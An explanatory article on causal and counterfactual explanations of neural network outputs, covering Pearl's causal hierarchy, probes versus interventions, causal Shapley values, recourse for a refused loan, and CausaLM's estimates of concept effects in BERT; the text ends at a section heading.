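# Counterfactual and Causal Explanations of Neural Network Outputs

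## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Counterfactual and causal explanations account for a particular output of a neural network by comparing the actual case with one that did not happen. Suppose a network labels a restaurant review as negative. We can ask whether the label would have been different if the reviewer had liked the food, if one of the numbers the network computed along the way had been larger, or if its engineers had trained it on other reviews. Each answer is a claim about cause and effect. Researchers who make such claims take most of their vocabulary from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose work since the 1990s has given cause and effect its own mathematical notation.

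Researchers developed this notation in fields such as epidemiology, where they cannot observe the whole mechanism they are studying, and later applied it to neural networks. In a network they can inspect every number in the mechanism, so different questions are hard.

### A network as a chain of computations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages, or layers. In a text classifier, the input x encodes the words, and the output y is a list of probabilities, one for each label. The first layer computes a₁ = f₁(x), the second computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the last layer, which outputs y. Training fixes these functions. The numbers in the intermediate lists are the network's activations, and the activations at one place in the network for one input make up a representation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe large language models with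 this same chain and want researchers to state their claims about the inside of networks in causal terms.

Each list in the chain would have been different if the one before it had been different, so the network is a simple structural causal model.

### Seeing and setting

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function of its direct causes and, where needed, random noise. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model by four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model accounts for; a function for each variable it accounts for; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness in the model comes from that distribution, so once the background variables have their values, the functions determine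 everything else.

One of their examples concerns a drug for a deadly disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease, which no one records. Of the resistant patients, 95% show a symptom, high blood pressure, and no other patient does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of the patients with the symptom and to 10% of those without it. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. A population of 10,000 that follows these rules looks like this:

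| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150, of whom 2,150 survive | 350, of whom 245 survive |
| Not resistant | 750, of whom 0 survive | 6,750, of whom 2,025 survive |
| All patients | 2,900, of whom 74% survive | 7,100, of whom 32% survive |

Hospital records would contain only the bottom row, and anyone reading them would want the drug. But if officials gave it to everybody, all 2,500 resistant patients would survive and the other 7,500 would die, so survival would be 25%. If officials withheld it from everybody, 1,750 resistant patients and 2,250 others would survive, which is 40%. The drug does harm on average, although patients who took it did much better than patients who did not.

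Resistance explains the gap. It causes the symptom, which leads doctors to prescribe the drug, and it also helps patients survive. Among patients who took the drug, 74% were resistant, compared with 5% of those who did not. A common cause that makes two variables vary together, beyond any influence of one on the other, is called a confounder.

Pearl's notation keeps the two questions apart. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability of survival among patients whom one finds taking the drug, here 0.74. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability of survival when someone sets X to 1 from outside, here 0.25. To compute the latter, delete the function that normally determines X, put the constant 1 in its place and leave every other function alone. The intervention cuts X off from its usual causes, so resistance can no longer influence who gets the drug. A randomised trial does the same thing physically,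 by letting a coin toss decide on the treatment. The usual summary of such a comparison is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

E stands for the mean, and Y is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies. The drug's average treatment effect is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, while the difference in the records is +0.42.

*Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), gives an even simpler example. The barometer on an espresso machine is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its needle to zero does not change that pressure.

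Records can sometimes stand in for a trial. In the drug example, doctors look at the symptom and at nothing else that bears on survival, so among patients with the same symptom the drug goes to a fair sample. One can therefore compare like with like and then weight each group by its share of the population:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sum runs over the values z of the symptom Z. For the treated, it gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25. We get this correct answer without running an experiment or measuring resistance.

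This works only because the symptom is the right variable to hold fixed, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone which variable that is. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates this by using one set of figures in two stories. In the first, 273 of 350 patients recover with a drug (78%) and 289 of 350 without it (83%), yet the drug takers do better both among men (93% against 87%) and among women (73% against 69%). Women take the drug more often and recover less often with or without it, so gender is a confounder, and the separate figures for men and women correctly show that the drug helps. The second story has the same counts, but the labels "drug" and "no drug" are swapped, and gender is replaced with blood pressure measured after treatment. The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, so comparing patients with equal blood pressure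 would hide part of its effect, and the combined figures are the right ones to use.

The same problem arises with neural networks. An analyst who wants to measure the effect of one property of a text on a classifier has to decide which other properties to hold fixed, and some of these may be consequences of the property being studied.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions about association concern what an observation tells us about something else. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Questions about intervention concern what will happen if somebody acts, for instance by doubling the price. Counterfactual questions concern how something that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions,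 such as whether a headache that is now gone would be gone if the person had not taken aspirin.

Counterfactuals differ from interventions because they concern a particular case, and what happened in that case is evidence. For example, we might ask whether a patient who died without getting a drug would have lived with it. Pearl writes this question as P(Yₓ₌₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0), where the subscript is the imagined treatment and the conditions after the bar are the facts. A structural causal model gives the answer in three steps.

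1. Infer the noise from what happened. Of the 10,000 patients, 4,830 died without the drug. Only 105 of them were resistant, so the probability that this patient was resistant is 105 / 4,830, or 0.0217.
2. Make the change: replace the function for X with the constant 1.
3. Recompute the outcome with the noise from step 1. With the drug, resistant patients live and the others die, so the answer is 0.0217.

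Kaddour and colleagues use the standard names for the steps: abduction, action and prediction. The intervention do(X = 1) gave 25% for the whole population. For this patient the figure is about 2%, because her death without the drug strongly suggests that she was not resistant. Applying the same steps to the 2,270 patients who survived without the drug shows that 89% of them would have died had they taken it, so the doctors were prescribing fairly well.

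Data from one level do not in general settle questions at the level above. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for almost every structural causal model, meaning that a model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. They illustrate the gap between association and intervention with two coin tosses. In one model, the first coin decides whether a patient gets treatment and the second decides whether she recovers, so treatment has no effect. In a second model, the patient gets treatment when the coins match. She recovers if the first coin lands heads. Treatment would also make her recover if the first landed tails and the second heads, but she never gets it in that case because the coins differ. Both models produce the same records, with each combination of treatment and recovery in a quarter of the cases. If everybody were treated, half would recover under the first model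 and three quarters under the second.

Similarly, the results of interventions do not always determine counterfactuals. If half the patients in a trial recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would not have recovered without it and kill the half who would have. A larger trial of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, because no patient can be in both arms.

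The theorem, however, concerns what can be inferred from data without the model. Someone who knows all the functions and the distribution of the noise can compute any quantity at any level, as the drug example showed. Anyone with a copy of a trained network has its functions.

### The world and the network

Explanations of a network's behaviour involve two causal systems that are easy to confuse. The first is the world that produces the input, where, for example, a journalist with a subject, opinions and a style writes an article. The second is the network, which takes the article and computes a label. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), a study of text classifiers, describes both. Concepts C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ are properties of the input that people can name, such as the politician under discussion or the presence of positive adjectives. A function g combines the concepts with noise to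 produce the text, X = g(C₀, …, Cₖ, noise). The network then turns X into a representation, and a classifier turns the representation into probabilities.

Confounding comes from how the network's inputs were produced. Their running example is a classifier that labels political articles as positive or negative. A commentator with liberal views, writing about a conservative politician, will choose harsh adjectives and also express disapproval in other ways. The difference between the classifier's average output on articles with positive adjectives and its average output on articles without them therefore mixes the influence of the adjectives with that of the politician. A correlation between a politician's name and negative labels could mean that the classifier has a political bias, or only that it responds to adjectives and that articles about this politician contain harsh ones. Recording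 the network's outputs more carefully cannot separate the two influences, because they were already mixed in the articles it received.

Interventions on the network's side are another matter. Run the network on an input, stop at some layer, overwrite the representation h with another list of numbers h′, and let the remaining layers compute the output. This is do(h = h′), carried out literally. It gives a counterfactual as well. The input is on file, so if the computation involves no random draws there is no noise to infer, and step 1 of the procedure costs nothing. Pearl remarks that nobody can re-run an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. One can re-run a network on the same input as often as one likes. (When a language model picks its words at random, the draws have to be kept or reconstructed, which takes more work.)

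Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a language model that sometimes refuses requests. At the level of association, the question is whether certain activations predict refusal. At the level of intervention, it is whether overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses. At the counterfactual level, it is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it had complied with. Joshi and colleagues also hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for a question that names the prompt, the layer and the replacement, since one more run answers it. The warning has more force for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows beforehand which activations, if any, correspond to it. They also point out that intervening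 on a large scale takes many runs and that people often have to judge the results.

Determining how a text would have differed is harder than determining how a classifier would respond to it. One can run the classifier on any text, but the article its author would have written about a different politician, with everything else the same, does not exist. Deleting the adjectives from an article is simple, but changing the politician is hard because the choice of politician also influences the topics, the other people who appear and the adjectives. Feder and colleagues suspect that a classifier could still identify the politician even with the name deleted.

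In 2021, automatic generation of counterfactual texts was judged out of reach in most cases. Language models can now rewrite an article fluently on request, but the rewrite is only an approximate counterfactual, and it can't be checked against the true one because nobody can observe it. The same is true of people. When a woman is promoted, nobody can observe the career she would have had as a man. Any estimate of a concept effect, the change in a model's output when one concept changes and the others stay fixed, has to deal with this missing observation.

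### What a probe can establish

Researchers often look inside a network with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the input from a representation. Even if a probe can predict from the activations at layer 10 whether a review mentions dessert, the network may not use that information to produce its output.

A toy network shows why. Its representation consists of two numbers: h₁ is 1 if the review praises the food, and h₂ is 1 if it mentions dessert. The output is y = h₁. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 reviews praise the food, and that 450 of those mention dessert, as do 50 of the rest. A probe for dessert will be right every time, because h₂ contains the answer, and h₂ agrees with the network's output in 900 of the 1,000 reviews. Yet overwriting h₂ with the opposite value in every review changes none of the outputs. Dessert is associated with the output because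 diners tend to order it when they have enjoyed the meal. The network represents whether a review mentions dessert but doesn't use that information, much as the barometer's needle tracks the pressure but doesn't influence it.

The probe can succeed even if the network discards h₂. It would still predict dessert correctly in 900 cases from h₁ alone, by using the correlation in the reviews.

In Pearl's terms, a probe shows an association, while the claim that the network uses a property is about intervention. Joshi and colleagues apply this distinction to refusal. Activations at some layer may predict refusal accurately because that layer causes refusal, or because an earlier layer encodes something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. Only an intervention can distinguish these two explanations. Joshi and colleagues also cite cases in which a probe had high accuracy but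 pushing the representation along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

The same paper includes a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of neural networks. In roughly half, the wording could suggest a stronger causal relationship than the method supported. This is not a count of errors, because the study had to assign verbs such as "encodes" to a level, and many authors may use the word more loosely. But a reader who takes "the model encodes gender" to mean that gender affects the output has moved up a level without evidence from an intervention.

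## Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan and she asks why. Kaddour and colleagues use this as the running example in their survey's chapter on explanations, where they sort causal explanations into two classes. A feature attribution scores each input's contribution to the output. A contrastive explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. The contrastive class contains nearest counterfactual explanations, which describe an application that would have succeeded, and algorithmic recourse, which recommends actions to the applicant.

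*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives a numerical example of a refused loan. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The software approves an application if salary + 5 × savings is at least $225,000, and her total is $200,000. Salary also affects savings: savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects savings. In the paper's simulated population, U averages zero and the average salary is $100,000, so average savings are $30,000 and the average total is $250,000.

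A higher salary can mean two things here. A clerk could intervene on the software by typing a larger number into the salary box and leaving the savings box alone, or the applicant could get a raise, an intervention on the world that would make her savings grow too. Much of the disagreement about how to explain the refused loan arises because people have different interventions in mind.

### Scoring the inputs

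Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, proposed what they believed was the first method of feature attribution for neural networks built on causal principles. They treat the trained network as a structural causal model and define the average causal effect on the output y of setting input xᵢ to the value α:

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all values α that the input xᵢ could take. These values are assumed to be equally likely unless more is known about their distribution.

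The definition works for any function, including the bank's total. Setting salary to $75,000 and letting savings vary as they do in the population gives an expected total of $75,000 + 5 × $30,000 = $225,000. If salaries range from zero to $200,000, the baseline is $250,000, so the effect of her salary is −$25,000. If savings range from zero to $60,000, the same calculation gives an effect of −$25,000 for her savings.

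This calculation keeps average savings at $30,000 whatever the salary, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs do not cause one another, though they may have a common cause. This is reasonable for images, because changing one pixel does not alter its neighbours. It is also reasonable for the clerk, who can type in a new salary without changing the savings. But if people actually earned $75,000, their savings would average $22,500, and the effect of salary would be −$62,500. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) allows inputs to cause one another and splits the total effect into direct and indirect parts. By its definitions, a raise from $75,000 to $85,000 adds $10,000 to the applicant's total directly and another 5 × $3,000 = $15,000 through her savings.

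An experiment in *Neural Network Attributions* shows that an attribution can accurately describe a network even when the network ignores an input that matters in the data. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of numbers in which only the first three numbers determined the label. Their method nevertheless gave the third number a score of zero. They then replaced each of the three with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first position changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed 9, and noise in the third changed none. The network had learned to ignore the third number, so zero was the correct score. Integrated Gradients, a popular method that adds up the slope of the output along a path from a reference input, gave the third number a positive score.

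However, averaging over the other inputs gives everyone who earns $75,000 the same score for salary, regardless of savings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this as an advantage. For the function y = a × b, they object that Integrated Gradients gives a = 3 a far higher score when b is 100 than when b is 5. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 100 in one case and 5 in the other, and somebody asking about her own refusal would presumably want to know which case applies to her. In terms of Pearl's three levels, her question is counterfactual, whereas the average causal effect describes the result of an intervention.

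Shapley values are much more widely used. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its members. To apply them to a prediction, reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all the orders in which one could reveal them:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs revealed before input i, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are known. The scores always add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. For our applicant, that difference is −$50,000.

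Researchers disagree about v(S), that is, about how to fill in the inputs that are still hidden. Suppose we know only that the applicant earns $75,000. We could give her the savings of the whole population ($30,000 on average) or those of people on her salary ($22,500). Or suppose we know only that she has $25,000 in savings. People with that much earn about $84,000 on average in the simulated population, but handing someone $25,000 would not change her salary, so an analyst who intervenes would keep the average at $100,000. The choice makes a large difference to the scores:

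| How the hidden inputs are filled in | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole population (marginal) | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| From people with the same known values (conditional) | −$36,000 | −$14,000 |
| From what would follow if someone set the known values (causal) | −$43,750 | −$6,250 |
| The same, but always revealing causes before effects (asymmetric causal) | −$62,500 | +$12,500 |

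In the last row her savings count in her favour, because they are $2,500 higher than one would expect on her salary.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They imagine two inputs, each 0 or 1, that always agree, and a program that returns the first and ignores the second. Conditioning gives the ignored input a score of plus or minus a quarter, because seeing it tells us the value of the other. The score is supposed to describe the program, but it has picked up a correlation in the data, as the probe for dessert did. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers fed into the program. Anyone can change one of those numbers without changing the others, so a correct intervention draws the hidden inputs from their ordinary distribution. SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular, already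 did this as a shortcut for conditioning, which was hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this shortcut is the correct method and that the theory behind it was wrong.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, reject the distinction between the features and the numbers on the form. If a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, marginal values explain its predictions for an autumn day and a winter day at 13 °C identically, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Heskes and colleagues want to credit the season for its influence on temperature, and their causal version also separates direct from indirect effects. Of the −$43,750 for the applicant's salary, −$25,000 is direct and −$18,750 comes through savings. Kaddour and colleagues write that this work remedies the flaw that Janzing and colleagues found, but the two approaches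 are less compatible than that suggests. Both use interventions, yet their values for the same salary differ by $18,750.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and let each applicant replace up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring feature. Predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal scores than by conditional ones. But in a model of this kind, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in the log odds of default from setting that feature to its average with the others fixed, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do better. The experiment tests edits to the application form, not the effects of applicants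 actually changing their finances. In a second experiment, they simulated a cancer drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores found more of the 40 because they give some credit to correlated genes that the trained model had left out.

Both versions also have practical drawbacks, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains. Conditioning requires a model of how the inputs are related. The marginal version requires only the software and some past applications, but it runs the software on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a tiny salary with huge savings. The causal version also requires knowing, at least roughly, which inputs cause which. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) still calls the choice "not a settled matter", and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)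 asks researchers to at least name the version they computed. The applicant would need to know the version too, since it may determine whether her savings count for or against her.

### The nearest successful application

None of these scores tells her what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose to answer that directly, partly with European data-protection law in mind. Their explanation has the form: you got this result because your data had these values; if they had instead had those values, and everything else had stayed constant, you would have got that result. To find the new values x′, they solve

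minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original data, f the model, y′ the output the person wants, and λ a weight that is increased until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs, each divided by that input's typical deviation from its median. Using absolute changes favours solutions that alter few inputs and are therefore easier to explain.

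The applicant could have got the loan with a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. In the simulated population, salaries typically differ from the median by $20,000 and savings by about $6,500. Relative to these differences, the extra $5,000 in savings is the smaller change, so her explanation is "If your savings had been $30,000, you would have got the loan."

The counterfactual is true of the software, and one more run will confirm it. Finding it requires almost no knowledge of the world beyond the spread of each input. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they use no causal model and treat the inputs as if they were independent. That assumption is right for checking the bank's records, which they consider an important use, because correcting a mistyped savings figure will not change the applicant's salary.

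The method can also show what a model relies on. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their entrance-exam score, earlier grades and race, then asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the answer was a score of 33.5 and being white. The answer for the other Black student among their examples was of the same kind, so the network plainly used race. An answer that left race unchanged would not show that the network ignored it, since each answer describes only one way to change the prediction. The results also depended heavily on the measure of distance. An earlier measure produced students with a race of 0.3, and one with a grade average of 8.4.

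An applicant cannot follow advice to be white, and a designer can stop explanations from recommending such changes. But advice that looks feasible may still be bad, because acting on one input affects others. For example, the applicant who aims for a salary of $100,000 is asking her employer for more than she needs. In other cases the advice fails. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual explanation recommended a greater altitude, but the lower temperature there cancels the gain. Kaddour and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that a higher income would have got him the loan. He changes jobs to earn more, which resets his years of employment to zero, and the bank refuses him again.

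### From explanation to advice

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions. They represent an action A as an intervention in a structural causal model of the world and look for the cheapest one that works:

minimise over A: cost(A), subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x), where x′ = F_A(F⁻¹(x))

The function h is the bank's decision, F computes a person's features from the background variables, and F_A does the same after the action. The last expression, read from right to left, follows the sequence of abduction, action and prediction.

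1. Infer the noise from her data: U = $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to $85,000.
3. Recompute her savings: 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to her total, so a $10,000 raise covers the missing $25,000. If her savings stayed fixed, she would need a $25,000 raise. Karimi and colleagues measure the effort of an action as the change in the variable acted on, divided by that variable's range. By that measure, the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to her savings.

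They prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual produces the features it describes, in general, only if the variables one changes have no effects on other features. They also prove that their own method never recommends an action that takes more effort than a successful action taken from a nearest counterfactual. The second result is unsurprising, because their search includes all such actions.

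Choosing actions with a causal model can greatly reduce the effort an applicant needs to get a loan. On a set of German credit records, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 was to be 38. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait a year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period by two months. For 50 refused applicants, the actions implied by nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than the best interventions when the predictor was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. But Karimi and colleagues obtained the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the same records, then assumed the equations were correct when calculating what each action would achieve. No borrower tried the advice, so the comparison shows only how much effort applicants would save if the equations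 are right.

This method requires far more knowledge than the others, because we must know which variables affect which, by how much, and that no hidden common cause interferes. Even the equation in the savings example is doubtful. It's supposed to represent people who save 30% of their salary, but someone who saved 30% of $75,000 would have another $22,500 after a year and would qualify without a raise. The equation leaves out time and describes only how savings differ between people on different salaries.

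Karimi and colleagues allow for different kinds of action. If the applicant borrows from her family and goes on saving as before, the borrowed money adds to her savings, which still depend on her salary. Some variables can change only as a consequence of other changes, such as her credit score, which may rise when she earns more.

### Advice that has to jump

Even someone who knows the software perfectly faces another difficulty. Similar applicants should presumably get similar explanations, and researchers often require this, calling it robustness. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can always meet this requirement and also always point people toward a change that would help them.

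The idea of the proof can be shown with a single number. Suppose that software approves anyone whose number is −1 or below, or 1 or above, and that people can change their number by up to 1.5. Someone at −0.8 must go down, since reaching 1 would take a move of 1.8, and someone at 0.8 must go up for the same reason. If the recommended change varies smoothly between these two people, it must pass from negative to positive and so be zero somewhere in between. That advice is useless to the person who receives it, because everyone in between could get approval by moving.

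By the theorem, for any measure of benefit that meets some mild conditions, there is a continuous model on which every attribution method fails at least one of the two requirements. Nearest counterfactuals always point in a useful direction, so they sometimes change abruptly between similar applicants, while Integrated Gradients leaves some people without help because it is smooth in the paper's example. Van Erven had a similar problem when a website kept rejecting his photo for a Dutch railway card and he couldn't work out why. In an imitation of that system, which accepts a photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, several standard methods produced a flat, uninformative map for one rejected photo, although a darker background would have got it accepted.

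The conflict doesn't affect every model. The bank's rule is linear, so the approved applications form a region with a flat edge. Each refused applicant has a single nearest point on that edge, and the point moves smoothly as her data change. Fokkema and colleagues prove that smooth, useful explanations exist whenever the approved region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding a squared term to the rule can bring the conflict back. The theorem also extends to recourse with many causal models, though not all.

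Fokkema and colleagues argue that the problem matters even if exact ties between two directions are rare, because many people may be close to a tie, and each of them has a near neighbour who gets the opposite advice. They favour usefulness over robustness and suggest giving people a set of options, which can vary smoothly where a single recommendation can't. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended offering several counterfactuals, but because a person may be unable to act on the nearest one. Offering several options seems a good practical answer to the theorem, since an applicant who is told that either of two changes would be enough has little reason to mind that her neighbour's list is in a different order.

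### When the causal model is in doubt

Uncertainty about the causal model is harder to handle. If savings rise by only 10 cents per dollar of salary, the $10,000 raise brings the applicant's total to $215,000 and the bank refuses her again. If savings and salary are correlated only because of a common cause, such as age, she needs the full $25,000. According to the review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and offered a method that succeeds with high probability using only the graph of which variables affect which. Kaddour and colleagues describe another method that works even with hidden common causes, but it gives bounds on the average effect of an action instead of a single figure.

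*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) does not assume that the graph is known. It works out what an action would do for the individual under each candidate graph, and also allows for uncertainty in the equations. For our applicant, this kind of caution favours the nearest counterfactual after all. Another $5,000 in savings gets her the loan under every model above, because salary does not depend on savings in any of them. The raise is a smaller intervention by Karimi and colleagues' measure, but it works only if they are right about the 30 cents.

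A further uncertainty is that the applicant's circumstances may change before she reapplies. The usual calculation keeps her background conditions fixed, as Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. Her $2,500 of savings beyond what her salary predicts might reflect thrifty habits, which will last, or a year without dental bills, which may not. A $10,000 raise is certain to succeed if U stays the same, but succeeds only about 16% of the time if U is drawn afresh from the simulated population, where its standard deviation is $2,500. Plečko and colleagues also model cases in between, in which some conditions persist and others change. With records of the same people before and after they acted, one can estimate how much persists and test the model. Without such records, one has to assume how stable people's circumstances are.

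The bank may also change its software in the meantime. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) looks for changes by the applicant that would succeed under a range of predictors that fit the data almost equally well. This protects the applicant against retraining but not against a wrong causal model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) considers that people who follow advice may also become better or worse at repaying, so the bank's predictor has to adapt to the behaviour it encourages. It still assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

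## Removing gender and race from a mood classifier

A loan application has a separate field for salary, but a text has no such field for the gender of the person it describes. Changing one concept in a text tends to change others. In an example from Feder and colleagues, the choice of politician in an article also influences the adjectives. They designed CausaLM to avoid this problem by changing the network's representation of a text instead of the text itself.

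### The causal concept effect

The quantity they want to estimate comes from work on images. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe a process that turns concepts, such as the presence of a car, into a picture I, which a classifier f turns into an output. The causal concept effect of a concept C₀ is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

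This is the average treatment effect from the drug example, with a concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome. The definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing the others, which may be impossible if, for example, two concepts exclude each other.

In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They could compute the exact effect of colour by recolouring the bars and running the network again. The effect was zero, because with enough training data the network had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, an established method that scores concepts using correlations, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

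Photographs are harder to edit than coloured bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warned that such a model can learn the confounding in its training data and, for instance, generate cars when asked for bicycles.

### Training BERT to forget a concept

CausaLM works without generated texts. Feder and colleagues applied it to classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to fill in missing words. They used CausaLM to measure the effect of gender on a classifier that labels sentences by mood.

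1. Continue training a copy of BERT on its original tasks, so that it still represents language well.
2. Meanwhile, train a small classifier to predict gender from the copy's representations, and adjust the copy to make those predictions worse. Researchers call this adversarial training.
3. Train another small classifier to predict race, and adjust the copy to make those predictions better. Race is here a control concept, one that the analyst wants to preserve because removing gender might damage it.
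4. Fit one mood classifier to the representations of the ordinary BERT and a new one to those of the altered copy.
5. Run both on the same test sentences and compare their outputs.

The first three steps happen together, by minimising

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ × L_concept

The terms measure errors in predicting missing words, whether one sentence follows another, race, and gender. Training adjusts the gender classifier's parameters to reduce L_concept and, because of the minus sign, adjusts BERT's parameters to increase it. The weight λ was 1 in all the experiments.

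For each sentence, the estimated effect is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' output probabilities. If the ordinary classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Feder and colleagues average this effect over the test set.

### Estimated and true effects

To check the estimates, the researchers needed texts for which they knew the true effect. They made 33,738 mood-labelled sentences from 42 templates and could switch the gender or race of the person in each. For example, "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" becomes a sentence about Dan, with "he" for "she", or one about Nia, whose name comes from a list of African-American names. The true effect is the average change in the ordinary classifier's output after the switch. For adjectives, they used product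 and film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and deleted every adjective to get the counterpart.

They also made three versions of each dataset, with increasing correlation between the concept and the label. For gender and race, they compared CausaLM with iterative nullspace projection, which uses linear algebra to remove a concept from the representation and has no control concepts.

| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | CausaLM | Nullspace projection |
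|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | not tested |
| Adjectives | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.351 | not tested |
| Adjectives | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.603 | not tested |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

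CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.039, although for race in the first version, an error of that size made the estimate three times too large. Gender had some effect on the classifier even where it was uncorrelated with mood. Feder and colleagues attribute this to information about gender already in BERT.

They also tried a comparison without any intervention, subtracting the classifier's average output on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. For gender in the least correlated data, this gave 0.02, far below the true effect of 0.086. A likely reason is that the true effect averages absolute changes, while the comparison averages the outputs first, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Confounding cannot explain the gap, because they had assigned the names at random. Deleting adjectives presumably makes good reviews look worse and bad ones look better,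 which would explain why the comparison gave only 0.01 for adjectives, against a true effect of 0.397.

The fourth dataset concerned topics, which nobody can delete from a review automatically. Feder and colleagues used a statistical model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They took the group most typical of film reviews as the concept and another group as the control. They had no true effect to compare against, so they checked whether the estimates were largest where the topic was most common. In the least correlated data, the estimated effect was 0.207 for film reviews, 0.185 for DVDs and 0.140 for electronics, which is the expected order. But the film topic makes up only 0.003 of an electronics review on average, so an effect of 0.140 seems large. The classifier may have lost the useful information that a review is not about a film, or the two classifiers may differ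 for reasons unrelated to the topic.

### Removing is not switching

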